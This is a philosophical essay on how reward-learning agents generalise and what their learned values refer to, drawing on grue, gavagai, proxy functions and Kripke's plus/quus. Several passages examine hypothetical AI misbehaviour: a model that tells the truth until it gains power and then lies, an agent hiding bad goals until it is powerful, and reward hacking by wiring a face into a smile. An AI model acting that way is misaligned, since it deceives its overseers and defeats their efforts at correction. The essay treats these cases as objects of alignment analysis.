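Boyd (1991) describes a realist conception of what those groupings might be tracking. A natural kind has defining properties that indicate, as a matter of fact and not of logic, a great many other properties. Knowing that a stone is an emerald tells a gemmologist roughly how hard it is and what it is made of. Knowing that an unexamined stone is grue tells her nothing more than that it is blue. (David Lewis went further and held that some properties are simply more natural than others, whatever anyone's interests.)

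The evolutionary part of this answer explains why humans have succeeded so far, but it does not guarantee that they will continue to. Selection acted only on the past, so a creature whose sense of similarity was due to flip next year would have left as many descendants as one whose sense of similarity was stable. An artificial learner has no such ancestry, so its designers would have to supply the sense of similarity that selection gave animals.

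Goodman's more general objection, as Hacking (2007) explains in *Natural Kinds*, was that a class can be relevant to a particular purpose, and that there is little to say in general beyond that. Facts about nature may well make a class relevant, but only once a purpose is given. A reward learner's value function is used to predict reward, and the most relevant class of events for that purpose may be those that set off the detector, even though the learner's designers have a different purpose.

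The designers may not want a natural kind. Yudkowsky argues that when they refuse to count a molecular smiley face as a smile, they are using an "unnatural" category, because its boundary depends on their own complicated values. The conception Boyd describes also requires a kind's defining properties to be natural and not social, and it is far from clear that "wellbeing" would qualify. An agent that was very good at identifying natural kinds would be unlikely to value smown faces, but it might still come to value something simpler than what its designers wanted.

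### The price of a switch

Computer science offers a way to quantify the suspicion that grue is artificial. A *prior* is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. If the shortest description of a hypothesis takes L bits, a simplicity prior gives it a weight proportional to 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose that describing "smiles until t, then frowns" takes 10 bits more than describing "smiles", before anyone has specified t. Another 10 bits can pick out one day from 1,024, a span of a little under three years. The smown concept for a particular day is then 20 bits longer. Since both concepts predict every reward before t equally well, the evidence cancels out of the comparison and only the prior remains:

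weight of "smiles" ÷ weight of "smown" = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

So the learner favours "smiles" by about a million to one over the smown concept for any particular day. But there are 1,024 possible days, each with its own smown concept, and together these concepts have about a thousandth of the weight of "smiles". The thousandth is the relevant figure for whether the agent will switch on *some* day. Both figures are small, and further mornings before t will not make either smaller, except by using up some of the possible dates.

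But the length of a description depends on the language, so Goodman's symmetry applies to this prior too. In a language with basic words for "smown" and "frile", "smown" has the shorter description and the definition of "smiles" has to mention the date, so the same prior would favour smown faces by a million to one.

A mathematical result limits how far languages can disagree. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in a programming language U, where U is universal, meaning that it can express any computation. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached independently in the 1960s, states that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that

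|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses a translator, written in U, that can run programs written in V. Attaching it to the front of any V program makes a U program that is longer only by the length of the translator. A second translator does the same in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer of the two.

Because c does not depend on x, the difference in length it allows becomes negligible for very long and complicated objects. For two short concepts, though, it can determine which has the shorter description. If "smiles" takes 100 bits in U and "smown" takes 120, a value of c just above 10 is enough to allow the reverse order in V, because the description of "smiles" could be more than 10 bits longer there and that of "smown" more than 10 bits shorter. Translators between ordinary programming languages are far longer than 10 bits.

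Data can often correct for a poor choice of language. A learner that initially favours a false hypothesis by 20 bits will abandon it once the evidence against it exceeds 20 bits. Before t, however, no observation counts against smown faces, so any preference the language introduced stays unchanged.

For an agent, the relevant language is its own world-model. A concept that already has a variable there has a short description, and one that has to be assembled from several variables has a longer one. The agent's designers cannot work out these lengths from how long the concepts take to say in English. If the world-model held about a million equally likely variables, picking one as the trigger for a switch would take about 20 bits. An efficient code would give shorter labels to frequently used variables. Suppose "someone is watching" has a 5-bit label. With the 10 bits for the switch itself,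 "smiles while someone is watching, frowns otherwise" would be 15 bits longer than "smiles", and the odds against it would fall from a million to one to 32,768 to one. It is an open question whether a brain-like learner would weigh concepts in anything like this way.

### Arvan's argument that alignment cannot be verified

In his Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) draws a drastic conclusion from grue-like functions. He discusses large language models, but the argument would apply to any learner.

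Arvan puts ChatGPT at about 1.75 trillion adjustable parameters and points out that users can give it an unlimited variety of prompts. Researchers can test only a tiny share of the situations such a system might face, and they cannot safely test the most important one, in which the system really has power over people. It might have learned the function "tell humans the truth", or it might have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie in pursuit of its own goals. Every piece of evidence before that moment fits both functions. Infinitely many such functions fit any test results, so Arvan concludes that no research can establish that a model is aligned until it is too late. He extends this to interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because it also provides only finite evidence. In his view, the remaining option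 is to manage AI systems as societies manage people, with police, armies and social incentives.

The date in Arvan's example has passed without any model taking power, so that function can no longer produce the lie. But the example was only an illustration, and it would work as well with a later date.

Arvan is right that passing a finite set of tests does not logically guarantee good behaviour afterwards. It is harder to show that the tests give no reason for confidence, because infinitely many rival hypotheses can be very unlikely even when taken together. If the first rival has a probability of half of one per cent, the second a quarter of one per cent, and each later one half that of the one before, their probabilities add up to one per cent. That leaves 99 per cent for "tell humans the truth".

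Arvan also makes the stronger claim that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, arguing that there are so many more misaligned functions. This would follow if every function were equally probable, but the functions on an infinite list cannot be. Their probabilities must add up to one, and equal probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive. It is also not obvious that there are more misaligned functions. For every date on which a model might start to lie, there is a harmless function on which it keeps telling the truth and starts to sign off more politely on that date.

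The argument also proves too much. Everything we know about police and social incentives comes from a finite record too, and that record fits the hypothesis that they deter people until some date and then stop. If functions of this kind make testing worthless, they also make Arvan's remedy worthless and leave no one with reason to be confident that bread will be nourishing next week.

Interpretability researchers can also answer that the trained network computes only one of the many functions that fit the test results, and its parameters determine which. For the network to start lying on a certain date, some part of it has to respond to the date. Researchers may not yet be able to find that part among 1.75 trillion parameters, but they would be searching a finite object. Arvan would reply that a model may keep learning and acquire a misaligned concept later. This is a serious objection for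 a brain-like agent, which keeps learning as it runs.

Critics of similar counting arguments have replied in online debates that deep neural networks favour simple functions. If so, the number of functions that fit the data matters less than whether the simplest of them is misaligned, and anyone predicting misalignment has to show that it is. Defenders answer that the simplest function may not be the one the makers intended.

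That answer suggests a better argument than the one about dates, and Arvan makes part of it. A model with bad goals that can reason strategically has a motive to hide them until it is powerful. Its behaviour would change at some point, but the description of its values would include no date or switch. The same is true of an agent that values smiles and pleases Ana only until it can wire her face into a smile. The 20-bit penalty on "smown" does not apply to "smiles", so a simplicity prior offers no protection here.

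A bias towards simplicity could even make matters worse. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that this bias can lead a model to a simplistic and dangerous substitute for complicated human values. The paper draws on a theory of Bayesian learning which predicts that a learner will sometimes prefer a simpler model to a more accurate one. Description lengths give a rough illustration. Suppose that a concept of Ana's wellbeing takes 40 bits and predicts every reward, while a cruder concept takes 20 bits but gets two rewards wrong, and that recording each exception takes 5 bits. The crude concept then takes 30 bits in total, so the learner prefers it. The learner would prefer the accurate concept only if the crude one got at least five rewards wrong, and a designer who did not know which situations produced these errors would have no reason to include enough of those situations in the training.

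## Quine's gavagai: what the valued concept refers to

Eventually an emerald will fit only one of "green" and "grue", so time or a suitable inductive bias can decide between them. In Quine's best-known example, the candidate referents are always present together. If his argument is right, there would be no fact about which of several things a learner's words refer to, even if it generalised perfectly. The same would presumably hold for the concepts it values.

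### Rabbits, stages and parts

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in different situations and notes whether speakers agree. Quine calls the stimulations that would make a speaker agree or disagree the *stimulus meaning* of the sentence.

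Suppose the stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match perfectly. The linguist then knows when speakers will accept the word, but not what it applies to. It might apply to rabbits. It might also apply to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as a foot that is still on the rabbit. Quine adds two stranger candidates, the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits and the abstract property of rabbithood. His argument has four premises:

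1. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage and an undetached rabbit part, and the reverse is true as well.
2. So anything that prompts agreement on one interpretation would prompt it on the others, and pointing at a rabbit is also pointing at a stage and a part.
3. Questions such as "Is this the same gavagai as that?" could separate the candidates, but the linguist must first decide which expressions mean "same" and "one". A different choice there can make up for a different translation of "gavagai".
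4. There are no facts about what words refer to beyond the facts about how speakers behave.

Therefore no fact makes "gavagai" refer to rabbits rather than to their stages or parts.

An example illustrates the third premise. The linguist points to a rabbit in the morning and again in the afternoon, and asks whether the two are the same gavagai. The speaker says yes. If the linguist has correctly translated "is the same as", this answer rules out stages, since a morning stage and an afternoon stage are different things. But the speaker's expression might instead mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", in which case a speaker talking about stages would also say yes.

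The fourth premise is the most disputed. According to *Is Everything a Set?* (Kemp 2017), Quine's "Ontological Relativity" (1968) assumes that any difference in meaning must show up in behaviour, and ultimately in which sentences people accept and reject. Someone who denies this can accept the rest of the argument and conclude only that the linguist lacks evidence.

Quine expects linguists to translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part", because they assume that the speakers are like them and have a short word for rabbits but none for rabbit stages or parts. He thinks the problem also arises in our own language and for words that don't refer to animals. For example, the name "Bernard J. Ortcutt", which belongs to a dean, has the same stimulus meaning as a general term that applies to each temporal segment of the dean.

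### From assent to reward

For an agent that learns from rewards, credit assignment can take the place of a speaker's agreement. Suppose again that the reward for the tea raised the value of variable 4071, which switches on when Ana comes in. The designers want to know what the variable stands for.

A photograph can set off the sensor when nobody is smiling, so the sensor and the smile can be told apart and are not a gavagai pair. Smiles, Ana and people can be told apart in similar ways. But any reward that arrives when Ana is present must also arrive when a stage of Ana and some undetached parts of her are present.

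Quine considers a similar case when he asks whether a "speechless animal" could show which things it takes to be identical. Conditioning reveals which things an animal treats as similar, as in the example of the red circle and the pink ellipse. But the difference between one rabbit seen twice and two rabbit stages depends on identity, not similarity. A reward history is a record of conditioning, so if Quine is right, it can show that the agent treats this morning's visitor as similar to yesterday's, but not that the agent takes them to be the same person.

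### Copying and replacing Ana

An agent that plans makes choices about the future, and these may reveal distinctions that pointing cannot. Suppose a machine can scan Ana and build an exact duplicate, including her memories. One night, someone offers to kill Ana painlessly and replace her with the duplicate. The smiles and rewards would continue as before.

The table shows how three agents would respond to offers involving this machine. It assumes that the duplicate is a different person from Ana, which some philosophers would dispute, and that the agents care about nothing else.

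| Offer | Values Ana | Values anything exactly like Ana | Values stages of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Ana with a duplicate | refuses | does not mind | refuses |
| Keep Ana and add a duplicate | does not mind | accepts | does not mind |
| A painful hour at the dentist, then a year without toothache | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The test separates an agent that values Ana, a particular woman, from one that values a type of thing. The difference matters in practice because the second agent would let Ana die if it could replace her, and might fill the house with copies of her. The reward history does not settle which kind of agent has been trained, since no duplicate has ever appeared in it.

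However, the test does not distinguish valuing Ana from valuing her stages. An agent that valued her stages would also refuse the replacement, because the duplicate's stages are not Ana's. The dentist example does not distinguish them either. An agent that values Ana's stages values the later ones too, so it could also accept today's stage suffering for their benefit.

No choice between possible lives for Ana could show whether an agent values Ana or her stages. Suppose an agent that cares about Ana gives each life she might lead a value V, on any basis. If a life contains n stages, a rival interpretation can give each stage the value V/n. The stages then add up to V for every possible life, so an agent that maximised the total would make the same choices as one that cared about Ana. The value of a stage would depend on the whole life it belonged to, which is an odd way to value stages, but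 the rabbit translation makes the same kind of adjustment when it reads "is the same as" as "belongs to the same rabbit as".

Similarly, an agent that wanted as many attached parts of Ana as possible would object to her having a haircut, but an agent that valued her parts only for what they contributed to her life would not. So designers can learn from an agent's choices what it counts as the same person, which they badly need to know. They cannot learn from those choices whether it values the person or a suitably connected series of stages, but that difference would not affect anything the agent did to Ana.

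### How words combine

Adjusting one interpretation to save another has to work for every sentence, and the British philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that it doesn't. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2007) presents part of this objection as a trilemma about what "white" applies to if "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts.

- If it applies only to white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot makes "white rabbit" true, because the foot is both white and a rabbit part.
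- If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" comes out right but "white house" comes out wrong.
- If it applies to parts of any white thing, houses are fine, but the white foot is itself a white thing, so the brown rabbit counts as white again.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor later added the case of a language with words we would translate as "rabbit" and "ear". If those words referred to undetached parts of rabbits and undetached parts of ears, the sentence we would translate as "something is both a rabbit and an ear" would be true, because a part of a rabbit's ear is an undetached part of both the rabbit and the ear.

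The objection applies to an agent because its world-model combines variables too. It may use the same variable for "cold" to predict what Ana will do and how the soup will taste. If variable 4071 stood for undetached parts of Ana and "cold" applied to cold things, the model would represent Ana as cold whenever her fingers were. An engineer could check the model's predictions to see whether it does. This evidence would come from how the agent uses the variable in its thinking and need not involve rewards.

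Williams thinks the objection defeats careless versions of Quine's proposal, but that a careful version may survive. He builds detailed theories of meaning for a fragment of English in which "rabbit" applies to whole rabbits, to momentary stages or to undetached parts. The stage theory draws on metaphysicians who hold, for independent reasons, that ordinary objects are stages. On their view, a candle that is bent now was straight this morning because the present stage has a straight counterpart from this morning. "Ana was running" can be true in the same way, even if "Ana" refers only to a momentary stage. Williams does not think anyone can prove that these theories agree with the ordinary one about every sentence, and Evans admitted that he had not ruled out every proposal. So it remains open whether the stage and part interpretations can be extended to a whole language.

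Research on vision suggests another reply to Quine. Raftopoulos and Müller (2002) argue in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* that the visual system picks out objects and follows them before it applies any concept to them. In the experiments they cite, people watched identical moving shapes and kept track of the ones a cue had marked at the start. Because the shapes looked the same, people must have relied on each shape's path through space and time. If an agent had a similar tracker, its designers could find out without any conversation whether it treated Ana as one continuing individual.

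This is good evidence that a creature can track sameness as well as resemblance. Quine doubted that conditioning could show this. But he could still redescribe the tracker as a device that links stages when they lie on a continuous path. And the tracker would not help with the replacement machine if the agent was in another room when the machines were exchanged.

### Remapping everything at once

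"Ontological Relativity" also contains a more general argument, which uses a *proxy function* and does not rely on things that are always found together. A proxy function is a rule that pairs each object with exactly one object, usually a different one. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, gives a small example from Robert Kirk. The function f sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon and the Moon to London, and leaves everything else alone. The name "London" now refers to Everest. To compensate, "is foggy" now applies to a thing if whatever f sends to it is foggy. "London is foggy" is still true on a foggy day in London, because the name refers to Everest and f sends a foggy city there. Similar changes to every other predicate leave the truth value of every sentence unchanged.

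The same thing can be done to an agent. Let f swap Ana with the kettle and leave everything else where it is.

| Variable | Usual interpretation | Remapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | Ana | the kettle |
| "the kettle" | the kettle | Ana |
| "is smiling" | applies to whatever is smiling | applies to whatever has a smiling partner under f |

The thought "Ana is smiling" is now about the kettle, and it is true whenever the kettle's partner is smiling, which is whenever Ana is. The reward history and everything the agent will ever do fit the new interpretation as well as the old one. Its plan to make Ana smile becomes a plan to give the kettle a smiling partner, which it can carry out only by making Ana smile. An agent that valued the sensor would behave very differently from one that valued smiles, but this remapping implies no difference in behavior. Kemp raises a similar doubt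 about whether a theory and its remapped version are genuine alternatives, since one could well say that they amount to the same thing.

Reynolds argues that the evidence does not support the two interpretations equally, even by Quine's standards. If he learned that Everest had never existed, he would still accept "London is foggy" on a foggy day, but he would reject its remapped translation, which mentions Everest. A defender can avoid this problem by letting f move London only if Everest exists. But the remapped sentence also supports inferences that the original does not, such as that f sends London to some object. Reynolds concludes that the argument gives no one a good reason to abandon the ordinary view of reference, which is weaker than showing that the ordinary view is true.

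A more familiar reply appeals to causes. Light from Ana's face switches on variable 4071, and the kettle plays no part in this. Kemp notes that Quine never seriously considered whether such causal constraints might belong to the ordinary notion of reference. If they do, they rule out the kettle but, as Williams points out, not rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts, because whatever is causally connected to a rabbit is typically connected to those as well.

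The two arguments therefore have opposite weaknesses. It is easy to prove that a proxy function preserves the truth of every sentence, but most of the referents it assigns have no relevant causal connection to the words. Stages and parts have the right causal connections, but no one has shown that they can serve as referents throughout a whole language.

### Putnam's paradox and Lewis's answer

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam drew a still more radical conclusion from a result in logic. Any consistent theory of the standard kind has a model, which is a collection of objects and a way of assigning the theory's words to them that makes every sentence true. If the world contains enough objects, the words can be assigned to things in the world so that the whole theory is true. So if the only requirement on reference is that it make the theory true, a consistent theory that passes every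 observational test anyone could ever carry out cannot be false.

For the agent, this would mean that a sufficiently well-organised world-model could never be wrong. If variable 4071 switched on for a photograph, that would always be correct on some interpretation, so nobody would have grounds for saying that the agent had mistaken the photograph for Ana.

Putnam answered the appeal to causes by arguing that "words refer to what causes us to use them" is one more sentence to add to the theory, and that a new interpretation can reassign the word "causes" along with all the others. Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* that this misunderstands the constraint, which requires the referents to actually satisfy the condition, whether or not the theory includes a sentence saying that they do. Whether light from Ana's face switches on a variable does not depend on how anyone interprets the verb "switch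 on".

The American philosopher David Lewis appealed to naturalness rather than causes. As *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains, he held that more natural things are more *eligible* to be referents. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances making people's beliefs true against giving their words eligible referents. For example, "tiger" means tigers, not animals that look like tigers from a distance, even if the second meaning would make a few more of someone's beliefs true. An assignment on which "Ana" refers to the kettle would do badly on this test, because "is smiling" would then apply to a very unnatural collection of things.

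Van Fraassen (1997) points out in *Putnam's Paradox* that this answer requires classes to be real and already divided into arbitrary and natural ones. Anyone who does not believe in that division cannot use the answer. Tim Button and Jared Warren, whose objection appears in *access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017), ask how creatures like us could have come to recognise where the natural divisions lie. Interpreters of Lewis also disagree about what the answer was for. According to *Lewis on magnetism*, Lewis was defending the possibility that our total theory is false, and the paradox was never about the reference of single words.

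Koslicki raises the most important doubt here in *Mereological Sums and Singular Terms*. A group of undetached rabbit parts stands out from its surroundings in density, chemistry and causal role just as clearly as a rabbit does. If naturalness ultimately comes from fundamental physics, as she takes Lewis to hold, it gives no reason to prefer the rabbit as the referent. Eligibility may rule out the kettle, but it doesn't rule out Quine's original candidates.

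Koslicki proposes to look instead at how people use names to follow things over time. "Bismarck" still refers to the same man when he loses some of his parts, and it does not refer to the soil that his body became. A fixed collection of parts, by contrast, no longer makes up a whole person when one part is cut off and thrown away, but it would still exist if all the parts lay scattered in a field. So if "the parts of Ana" means the particular bits of matter that make her up today, an agent could show that it did not mean this by treating her as the same person after a haircut. Doing so would not rule out the other reading, on which the phrase means whatever parts are attached to her at the time.

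Eligibility could also work against the designers. A voltage in the sensor's circuit is much closer to fundamental physics than a smile is, let alone a person's wellbeing. If a variable fitted the voltage and the smile about equally well, Lewis's rule would seem to favour the voltage.

### Infinitely many meanings

Psychologists often credit Quine with a different claim, that a child who hears a new word faces infinitely many possible meanings. Many infer that the child could never learn the word without strong built-in rules for eliminating most of them. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, note that Quine never explicitly said the possible meanings were infinite, and prove that the inference is wrong.

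Their model describes an ideal learner who hears the same word repeatedly. Each time, the learner lists the meanings that seem possible and keeps only those that have been on every list so far. The model assumes that the true meaning is always on the list and that every wrong meaning has some chance of being left off.

The second assumption is enough when the number of wrong meanings is finite. When it is infinite, the learner also needs to find some of them more plausible than others. Number the wrong meanings from the most plausible down, and let the chance that meaning m makes the list on a given occasion be

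a_m = c / m^γ

where c is less than 1 and γ is greater than 0. If the occasions are independent, wrong meaning m survives t of them with probability (a_m)^t. Learning succeeds if these probabilities, added up over all the wrong meanings, shrink to zero as t grows. With this formula they do, however small γ is.

The ranking can therefore be extremely weak. In one set of simulations, Blythe and colleagues used c = 0.99 and γ = 0.01 with up to 16,777,216 wrong meanings. The most plausible of these makes the list 99 per cent of the time and the least plausible about 84 per cent, so roughly 14 million candidates are on the list at each hearing. Yet the learning time depends almost entirely on the most plausible one. If ε is the share of learners who have still not identified the word, the time is approximately

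t = ln ε / ln c

For ε = 0.01, this gives about 458 hearings. If the most plausible wrong meaning appeared on the list only 90 per cent of the time, 44 hearings would be enough.

Plausibility must decline fast enough down the ranking. If it declines only logarithmically, an infinite supply of wrong meanings can prevent the learner from ever finishing, although in one example the problem would appear only with about 10¹⁸ or more of them. The first assumption matters less, because a more forgiving learner can succeed even when the true meaning is missing from most of the lists, provided it appears more often than any other.

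These results show that a huge number of rival concepts does not by itself prevent learning from rewards. But the learner in the model converges on whatever is always present when it hears the word. If a reward replaces the word, the sensor reading is what is always present, and an efficient learner of this kind would only converge on it sooner.

Blythe and colleagues accept that the model also does not solve Quine's own problem. Two meanings that always apply together violate the second assumption, so a learner cannot tell them apart however often they hear the word. Blythe and colleagues suggest that learners find "rabbit" more plausible than "undetached rabbit parts". They add that a learner who thinks of the parts will also have thought of the rabbit, so eliminating the rabbit eliminates the parts. This works if the word means "grass", because the learner will eventually hear it with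 no rabbit in view, but not if the word means "rabbit", because the true meaning is never eliminated.

The model also starts with one meaning stipulated as the true one. That is reasonable in a study of learning, but Quine asked what could make that meaning the true one. A ranking in the learner's head can explain why the learner settles on "rabbit" without explaining why "rabbit" is correct.

### Gavagai and language models

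In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) apply Quine's argument to present-day AI. They argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before it makes sense to ask whether they share values. They use the gavagai example to argue that fluent English is not enough to show that concepts are shared. Even if ChatGPT uses a word correctly in many conversations, the word may not mean the same thing to it as to the user. They recommend grounding words in images, sounds and physical experience, letting systems refine their concepts through interaction with people, and testing the results against what psychologists know about human concepts.

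Most of Rane and colleagues' examples of misaligned concepts are more ordinary than Quine's. One image classifier had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. A picture of a wolf on grass would expose the mistake. Training with several senses should help in cases like this, because each sense adds situations in which one candidate referent is present without the other. It would not help with rabbits and rabbit stages, since anyone who sees or touches one also sees or touches the other. Rane and colleagues also want to test mutual understanding by shared conceptual structure rather than by the use of language. Quine could ask what the parts of that structure refer to, and the same candidates would arise. Their case for checking a system's concepts does not need Quine's argument, because people and machines can agree about every case they have discussed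 and disagree about the next one.

Rane and colleagues' comments on reinforcement learning from human feedback bear more directly on rewards. In this method, people rank a system's outputs, the rankings train a model to predict what people will prefer, and that model then supplies the rewards. Rane and colleagues point out that the feedback acts on behaviour, and that no one knows exactly how it changes the system's concepts or whether it encourages human-like ones. Experiments can investigate this, unlike the choice between Ana and her stages, by testing a trained system on cases its raters never saw and by examining which of its internal variables the training changed.

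## Kripke's rule-following problem: what would make one generalisation correct

When engineers complain that an agent generalised wrongly from its rewards, they imply that some other generalisation would have been right. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked what could make one generalisation correct and another mistaken. He set out the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Kripke warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of his version, so philosophers usually attribute the argument to "Kripke's Wittgenstein" or to the imaginary sceptic who presents it.

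### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has done many additions, but only with numbers below 57. She now works out 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. The sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He defines a function called *quus*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

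Plus and quus give the same result for every problem Jones has ever done. The sceptic suggests that she has meant quus by "plus" all along. If so, and if she wants to keep using the word as she always has, the right answer is 5.

The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, whatever anyone thinks. He disputes what Jones means by "+", and so whether her "68 + 57" refers to that sum.

Better evidence would not help Jones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her past behaviour and her mind. He asks which of these facts constitutes her having meant plus, not how she knows that she did. If none does, there was nothing for her to know. The same reasoning applies to what she means now.

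Jones might answer that she learned a general method. To add two numbers, she counts out two piles of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has counted only finitely many piles, and the sceptic can reinterpret "count", and any further instruction she offers, just as he reinterpreted "plus".

Appealing to simplicity does not answer the sceptic either. A simplicity prior can favour the hypothesis that Jones meant plus over the hypothesis that she meant quus, but the sceptic is asking what would make either hypothesis true. Later observations do not settle this question. Examining an emerald for the first time after t will tell us whether "green" or "grue" was the right generalisation, but if Jones answers 125 again tomorrow, she may mean plus and be right, or mean quus and have made a mistake.

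The argument also applies to desires. A person who wants one brand of cigar has not got what she wanted if she smokes another, so a desire, like a rule, sorts cases into those that accord with it and those that do not. Kripke also gives an example without numbers, the *tabair*, which is a table anywhere except at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair there. Similarly, the agent's variable 4071 might stand for Ana's sister in the attic, where the agent has never been, and for Ana everywhere else. If the agent later meets the sister in the attic and the variable stays off, that could show that it stands for Ana there too, or it could be an error.

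### What Jones would say

The most widely discussed answer is that Jones means plus because of how she *would* respond if someone asked her. A similar answer looks promising for a reward learner, because even if its history contains no photograph of Ana, its parameters already determine how highly it would rate a plan to get one. Perhaps the agent values whatever it would rate highly. Kripke raises three objections to such answers.

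The first is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so there is no answer she would give. The sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus for every number within her reach and to give 5 for the rest. Similarly, some plans are too complicated for an agent's value function to represent. Two candidate values that differ only about those plans will never lead this agent to act differently, so its designers may not care which it has, though they would have more reason to care if they were about to give it more memory.

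Dispositions also include tendencies to make mistakes. Smith never carries when she adds, so she always answers 28 to 19 + 19. If she means whatever function her answers follow, then she never makes a mistake, because she is correctly calculating an unusual function that involves no carrying. By the same reasoning, if the agent rates photographs of Ana as highly as it rates her, then it values photographs too and could never mistake one for Ana. But the designers need to distinguish an agent that cares about Ana and is easy to fool, which they could help by giving it better eyesight, from an agent that is content with pictures.

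Finally, a disposition concerns what Jones will do, but if she means plus, she *ought* to answer 125 even when she is exhausted and about to write something else. Anandi Hattiangadi and Åsa Wikforss, among others, dispute this objection, denying that meaning imposes obligations. But most philosophers accept that words have correct and incorrect applications, which is all the first two objections require.

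### Machines that break down

The same problem arises for an artificial agent, even when its program is known. Kripke considered the suggestion that Jones means plus because she works like an adding machine. A written program is a string of symbols, so the sceptic can ask how to interpret it. The physical machine is finite, and it can break down when gears slip or wires melt. Suppose it prints 5 when someone enters 68 + 57. If its designer built it to add, it has malfunctioned, but a different designer might have counted on a wire melting at exactly that point, in which case it is working as intended. Because the physical machine is the same in both cases, Kripke concludes that a machine malfunctions only relative to the program its designer meant it to follow.

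The same problem arises in modern hardware. A common 16-bit number format stores results above 65,504, its largest finite value, as infinity. Suppose an agent stores its estimates of value in this format and pursues a plan because the plan's estimated value has overflowed. An engineer can predict the agent's behaviour by accounting for the overflow, without deciding whether it is part of the agent's values or an error in calculating them, but has to decide before repairing the agent.

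Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion from reinforcement learning theory in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They adopt a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that nobody can establish whether a system meets any of these four conditions without making some prior choice, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame. In the smile example, even the boundary depends on whether we count the detector as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings.

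If a broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees, an observer can treat it as having the goal of doing so, just as they can treat a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that gives zero for everything is also compatible with any behaviour. We therefore need a further principle to pick out the meaningful goals. A common one, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ask how useful it is to explain the system in terms of goals.

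Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples do not support so strong a claim. Saying that the thermostat's output is stuck at 20 predicts its behaviour just as well as saying that it wants 20 degrees. For an agent that finds a new way to Ana each time someone locks a door, a description without goals would be far longer and predict less. Dennett's test reflects this real difference between the two cases, but it cannot choose between two goals that predict the same behaviour.

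### Preferences and mistakes

The problem about mistakes has a mathematical counterpart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how a machine could work out what people want by watching them. They make the task as easy as they can by letting the observer know the person's whole policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible state. This is far more information than any finite record contains, and it is close to a complete list of the person's dispositions.

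The observer then has to split π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. A pair fits if p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of some pair that fits, because a planner can ignore its input and produce π.

Suppose an agent carries tea to Ana safely, except that it always spills some on her when the cup is very full. At least five accounts fit this policy exactly.

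| What the agent wants | How it plans | The spill is |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's comfort | Well, except that it misjudges full cups | a mistake |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores wants | neither mistake nor success |
| To do exactly what it does | Perfectly | a success, like everything else it does |
| To avoid doing exactly what it does | By always choosing the worst option | a mistake, like everything else it does |
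| Ana's discomfort | By reversing the planner in the first row | a rare success |

The middle three look like cheating, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this does not help. They measure complexity by K, the length of the shortest program, and argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy.
2. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns this pair into π.
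3. Another short instruction turns π into any of the three degenerate pairs in the middle rows.
4. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair of all.

The last row needs only two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner. If c is the length of the longest of these conversions, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

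If the two minus signs take 3 bits to encode, a simplicity prior can favour Ana's comfort over her discomfort, or the reverse, by at most eight to one. More observation would not change the odds, since both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour.

They give reasons to expect the true account to be more complex than the degenerate ones, but they do not prove it. A true account of a person would have to state the exact size of every bias. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and one person's judgements may change with how the question is asked. If the true account is more complex, a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate ones.

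The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one where the conversions are short. This assumption makes the proofs easy, but it is fair, because reversing a sign or choosing the best available action takes a line or two in any ordinary language. Someone could still invent a language in which the true account is a single digit, much as Goodman's speakers had a short word for grue.

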